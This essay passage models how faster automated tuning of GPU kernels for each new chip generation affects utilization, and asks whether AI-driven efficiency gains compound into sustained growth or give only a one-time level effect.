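How much a delay matters depends on which of these measures the company cares about. If the stock grows smoothly, the new generation delivers 0.82 unit-years of compute in its first year, because most of the chips arrive late in that year, and 2 unit-years in each later year. With four more years of service, an optimization that arrives a year late misses only 9% of the compute it could have saved. Measured as a share of all the compute running at the time, it misses about 40%. A unit of compute is usually worth less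 later, when chips are cheaper, so the real loss is between the two.

Few kernels last five years, though. If a new model makes a kernel obsolete two years after the chips arrive, a one-year delay loses 29% of the compute the kernel could have saved.

### A run of hardware generations

Each new generation starts with poorly tuned code again, and a simple model shows what faster tuning adds over many of them. Let *u0* be the utilization when a generation arrives and *u\** the ceiling that tuning can eventually reach. After *t* months, utilization is

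u(t) = u\* − (u\* − u0) × e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ sets the length of the lag. The gap to the ceiling shrinks by 63% every τ months, and after three times τ only 5% of it is left. If the owner replaces all its chips every *L* months, integrating this formula from 0 to *L* and dividing by *L* gives the average utilization over a generation:

average = u\* − (u\* − u0) × (τ/L) × (1 − e^(−L/τ))

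The average depends only on the ratio of τ to *L*, so halving the lag leaves it unchanged if new chips also arrive twice as often.

For illustration, let *u0* be 35%, *u\** 70% and *L* 24 months. With a τ of 12 months, the average gap to the ceiling is 35 × 0.5 × 0.865, or 15.1 percentage points, and average utilization is 54.9%. With a τ of one month, the average gap falls to 1.5 points and average utilization rises to 68.5%, so the same chips do 1.25 times as much work.

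| Time between generations | Average utilization, τ = 12 months | Average utilization, τ = 1 month | Gain from faster tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 58.9% | 69.0% | 1.17 times |
| 24 months | 54.9% | 68.5% | 1.25 times |
| 12 months | 47.9% | 67.1% | 1.40 times |

Faster turnover increases the gain because the poorly tuned first months are a larger share of each generation. With slow tuning and a new generation every year, the code reaches only 57% before the next chip arrives.

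The result is sensitive to the ceiling. With a starting point of 34% and a ceiling of 56%, roughly what Nvidia's training benchmark showed for the H100, the 24-month gain is 1.18 times instead of 1.25.

Assuming that the whole fleet is replaced at once also exaggerates the benefit, since a growing company adds new chips gradually and has few of them in the months when their software is worst. If total compute triples every year and the company buys only the newest generation, the gain across the fleet is about 1.13 times with a new generation every 24 months, and 1.19 times with one every 12 months.

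#### Why this is a level effect

Now suppose that each generation also has twice the peak speed of the last. Taking the first chip's peak as 1, three successive generations deliver an average of 0.55, 1.10 and 2.19 with slow tuning, and 0.69, 1.37 and 2.74 with fast tuning. Output doubles each generation in both cases. Fast tuning always delivers 1.25 times as much as slow tuning, a constant lead worth about eight months of hardware progress. A company whose total compute triples every year could get the same increase by waiting about two and a half months.

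There is also little left to gain once the lag is short. Cutting τ from one month to zero would raise the average by only 2%.

Growth speeds up while the lag is shrinking. If τ falls over four years from 12 months to one month, output grows nearly 6% a year faster during those years, and then growth returns to its old rate. A company that measured its progress only during that period could easily conclude that automation had permanently raised its growth rate.

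Economists make the same distinction for technology in general. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, divide technological progress into inventing new techniques and improving existing ones. They argue that productivity growth on any single process is probably bounded, so long-run growth has to come from invention. They add that improvement has had huge level effects in some activities.

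*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a whole economy. In its semi-endogenous case, population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research spending mostly determine the level of output. The analogy with accelerators is loose, but kernel tuning, like research spending, mostly affects the level of performance, while better chip design sustains its growth, as population growth does for the economy.

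### A ceiling that keeps rising

The level effect would become a growth effect if the ceiling kept rising, but a ceiling on utilization can't rise for long. The usual practical limit on Nvidia's chips is 80 to 85% of peak, so a ceiling of 70% can rise by a factor of about 1.2 at most.

Automated tuning may raise the performance ceiling as well as shorten the lag. According to OpenAI, the best way to batch requests, divide a model among chips and store earlier results depends heavily on the workload. There were too many possible configurations to tune systematically, so its engineers relied on broad rules. OpenAI now uses GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze its traffic and tune for each scenario. If its engineers would never have done this by hand, automation has produced gains they would not have reached later on their own.

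In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, which would cause "growth spurts" that later fade. They give kernels as an example of a part with little room to improve. If kernel efficiency is at 50%, it can only double, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

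A spurt can also end because other parts of the system don't improve. Suppose a job needs two processes and each uses 50 units of compute. Making one process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, so the job becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement to that process reduces the total to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. An agent that keeps improving attention kernels runs into the same problem if it can't also speed up the network between the chips.

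Changes that reduce the work a chip has to do have a much higher ceiling. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on a fixed set of GPUs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. Better utilization can't explain the whole speedup unless the first version ran at 3% of the GPUs' peak speed or less. The rest must have come from better training methods.

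METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that those gains took about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speedup amounts to about 350 such steps compounded, or roughly 5,600 hours. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

Automating the search for better algorithms could therefore produce a growth effect, since there is still much room for improvement. But that search is a much broader task than refitting code to a new chip, and success at refitting is only weak evidence of success at the search.

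### Savings that help find more savings

The case for compounding usually rests on feedback. Tuning frees compute, the company uses some of it to search for better kernels, and those free more compute. Let *f* be the size of each round's gain as a fraction of the one before. Then the total is

total = first gain × (1 + f + f² + f³ + ...) = first gain ÷ (1 − f), if f is less than 1

With a first gain of 10% and an *f* of 0.2, later rounds add 2%, 0.4% and so on, for a total of 12.5%. With an *f* of 0.5, the total is 20%. For any *f* below 1, feedback enlarges the level effect but does not create a growth effect. If *f* is 1 or more, the gains keep coming until something else stops them.

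For kernels alone, *f* is probably small. As an invented example, suppose tuning makes a fleet 25% more productive, and kernel search gets 25% more compute as a result. If doubling the search makes kernels 5% faster, 25% more search makes them only about 1.6% faster. Then *f* is 1.6 ÷ 25, or 0.06, and feedback makes the total gain about 7% larger than the first gain. *f* stays small unless kernel speed responds strongly to extra search.

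Utilization would still be limited even if *f* were high. In the earlier example with 24-month generations, average utilization rises from 54.9% to at most 70%, a factor of 1.28, however strong the feedback is.

#### OpenAI's feedback loop

OpenAI claims that efficiency gains "can compound." *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient, in addition to the 20% saving in serving costs from kernel work. OpenAI describes "a tighter feedback loop" in which its ability to improve efficiency accelerates as its models improve and work more autonomously.

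The gain in token generation shows that a model can contribute directly to its own efficiency. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model, a small model that predicts upcoming tokens for the main model to check. It also started and monitored the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable.

In the strongest form of the argument, a better model finds savings throughout the system, those savings go toward training and running a still better model, and that model finds savings its predecessor missed. This loop doesn't depend on kernel improvements leading directly to further kernel improvements. The earlier calculation of *f* leaves the loop out because it assumes that the optimizer gets more compute without becoming more capable.

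However, OpenAI describes only one round of improvement, and it would take at least two comparable rounds to show whether the gains are growing. If Sol's successors cut costs by 10% and then 5% on the same hardware, each might finish its work sooner than the last, but the gains would be shrinking, with an *f* of about 0.5. Even a series of steady gains would be hard to interpret, because new chips and new models keep introducing untuned code.

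*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Critics say that agents so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. In that picture, each hardware generation is a new crop. Agents find its optimizations sooner than people would, but this doesn't increase the gains available from the next generation.

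METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest whose code people had already optimized extensively. Each model started from the 78th record with a budget of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions.

"Compound" can also refer to gains that multiply, rather than to feedback. OpenAI uses it this way in its engineering post, for improvements in different layers of its software. If they are independent, a 20% lower cost and 15% more efficient token generation would together give 1.25 × 1.15, or 1.44 times the output per dollar. That would be a real benefit, but it would be the same size whether or not one improvement had helped engineers find the other.

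OpenAI's price cuts are also weak evidence of a loop. It lowered the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80%. Even if Luna benefited fully from both of Sol's improvements, most of that cut would need another explanation, such as a more efficient model or a lower profit margin. OpenAI credits years of improvements and says Sol works "within a human-led process". The people who choose the goals and approve the results may limit how quickly one round can follow another.

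#### Money as a link in the loop

Lower costs can also bring in money for more chips. If a company passes a 20% cost reduction on to its customers and they buy 40% more, its revenue rises by 12%, and it needs 12% more compute to serve them despite the saving.

Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of loop in a fuller version of their model. They expect it to be slower than feedback within research, and it depends on customer demand and on investors' willingness to fund growth. It increases the number of chips more than the speed of each one, and the company still has to tune its code for every new generation it buys.

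### Feedback through better AI models

To estimate the broader loop, Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. It can if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

- The first is the long-run response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the estimate is 1.
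- The second is the response of research effort to AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it.
- The third is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate a value of 6.5.

The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast with its models. A fourfold speedup spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to about 9% per point.

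This estimate implies an *f* of about 0.6 for AI research as a whole, ten times the illustrative figure for kernel search. Feedback would then multiply the first gain by about 2.5 in percentage terms. A 1.25-fold increase in effective training compute from better kernels would eventually grow to about 1.7-fold, because better models would help researchers find better algorithms. The later gains come from those algorithms, so the limit on utilization doesn't apply to them. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments that faster kernels would allow.

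Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is very likely an overestimate. If the true speedup over those 16 points was twofold, *f* is about 0.3 and the 1.25-fold increase becomes just under 1.4-fold. The effect on research as a whole is smaller, since people's work is only part of what research requires. With either speedup, faster tuning produces a larger level effect but no lasting increase in growth.

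But the value may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note about their paper, two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they call the calibration "very loose" (METR 2026, an unpolished research update).

#### What changes under full automation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for compounding. It considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research. If each automated researcher needed half as much compute, a company could run twice as many, so making inference more efficient, for example with faster kernels, would directly enlarge the research workforce.

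Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. This is how strongly progress responds to more research labor, divided by how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, growth in the workforce outpaces the growing difficulty. Under full automation, *r* takes the place of *f*, so a value above 1 would produce a growth effect.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using the average of the underlying numbers, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

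Kernels can supply only a small part of that. A tenfold increase in the pace takes about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold improvement, but raising utilization from 35% to 70% is one doubling. Better kernels might help start the acceleration, but other software improvements would have to sustain it.

The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The data come from years when companies were rapidly buying more compute, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to extra hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make *r* too low.

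The need for experiments could be another obstacle. Faster kernels let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but they also let it train larger models. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the company would run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

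#### Fast progress without amplification

Rapid improvement alone does not show that any of these loops is strong enough to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder. In its simplest model, making a research team more productive speeds up progress but does not affect whether that progress amplifies itself. A system can also begin to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. The size of OpenAI's savings is therefore weak evidence about *f*. The relevant evidence would be how much each improvement adds to the next.

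Under the same model, estimates for a single company may be too low, because organizations that share their improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organization is. Kernel work does spread this way, as FlashAttention-4's techniques did. But the limit on a chip's utilization is the same for everyone, so sharing would mainly help the industry reach it sooner.

### Skills tied to one generation and the pace of new hardware

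Faster tuning could also have a growth effect if it led to faster hardware turnover. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) studies a related problem in economics, using a model in which each generation, or vintage, of technology requires its own skills. Under general conditions, a new technology in the model reaches peak use only some time after it appears, a delay similar to the lag in H100 software. If new technologies arrive faster, skilled workers shift toward the more recent ones, and those spread faster.

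*Experience vs. obsolescence* (2014) extends this model and finds that skill pays best in young vintages, where it is scarcest. The premium falls as a vintage ages and ends when the vintage disappears. If the same holds for kernels, an agent is most valuable in a chip's first months, before many people know how to program it.

These models support the view that faster tuning only shortens the lag. Chari and Hopenhayn's model assumes that the rate of technological change is set outside the model, so workers' skills affect how soon people use a new technology but not how soon the next one appears. Because the model assumes this, it can't show whether better tuning could lead to new chips sooner.

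*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) describes how faster re-tuning might compound. In its model, each technology's productivity is limited, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. But every switch temporarily reduces expertise, and bigger leaps reduce it more. The prospect of lower productivity can keep someone from switching at all.

In the utilization model, faster re-tuning could determine whether a new chip is worth buying. Suppose the new chip has twice the peak speed of the old one. The old chip runs at the 70% ceiling and the new one starts at 35%, so they do the same amount of work on the first day. Over the next 24 months, the new chip does 1.57 times as much work as the old one if τ is 12 months, and 1.96 times as much if τ is one month. If the new chip costs 1.6 times as much to own and run, as analysts estimated for the GB200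 relative to the H100, the buyer gains nothing by switching when τ is 12 months but gets 22% more work per dollar when τ is one month.

Kernel agents could greatly shorten the loss of expertise, since Nvidia's AVO took only seven days to improve on the best Blackwell attention kernels. But agents also seem to lose more expertise when the hardware changes more, as most of the tested models did when Arm introduced matrix tiles. Agents may therefore do worst on the designs that would benefit most from quick tuning.

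Faster tuning also reduces the performance lost when new chips arrive more often. Shortening the interval between chips from 24 to 18 months lowers average utilization from 54.9% to 51.9% if τ is 12 months, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% if τ is one month. With the shorter τ, a chipmaker could release designs more often without its customers losing much performance to poorly tuned software.

More frequent releases would raise the growth rate only if each chip still brought as large an improvement. If peak speed doubles with every generation, a 24-month interval gives growth of 41% a year and an 18-month interval gives 59%. If designers achieve only 1.68 times the speed in 18 months, growth stays at 41%. Even if speed still doubles every 18 months, the growth rate rises once to 59% and stays there unless the interval keeps shrinking.

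Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, and faster kernels don't shorten those. Better tuning would bring the next chip forward only if unfinished software were delaying its release, but Nvidia shipped Hopper and Blackwell long before anyone had written the best kernels for them.
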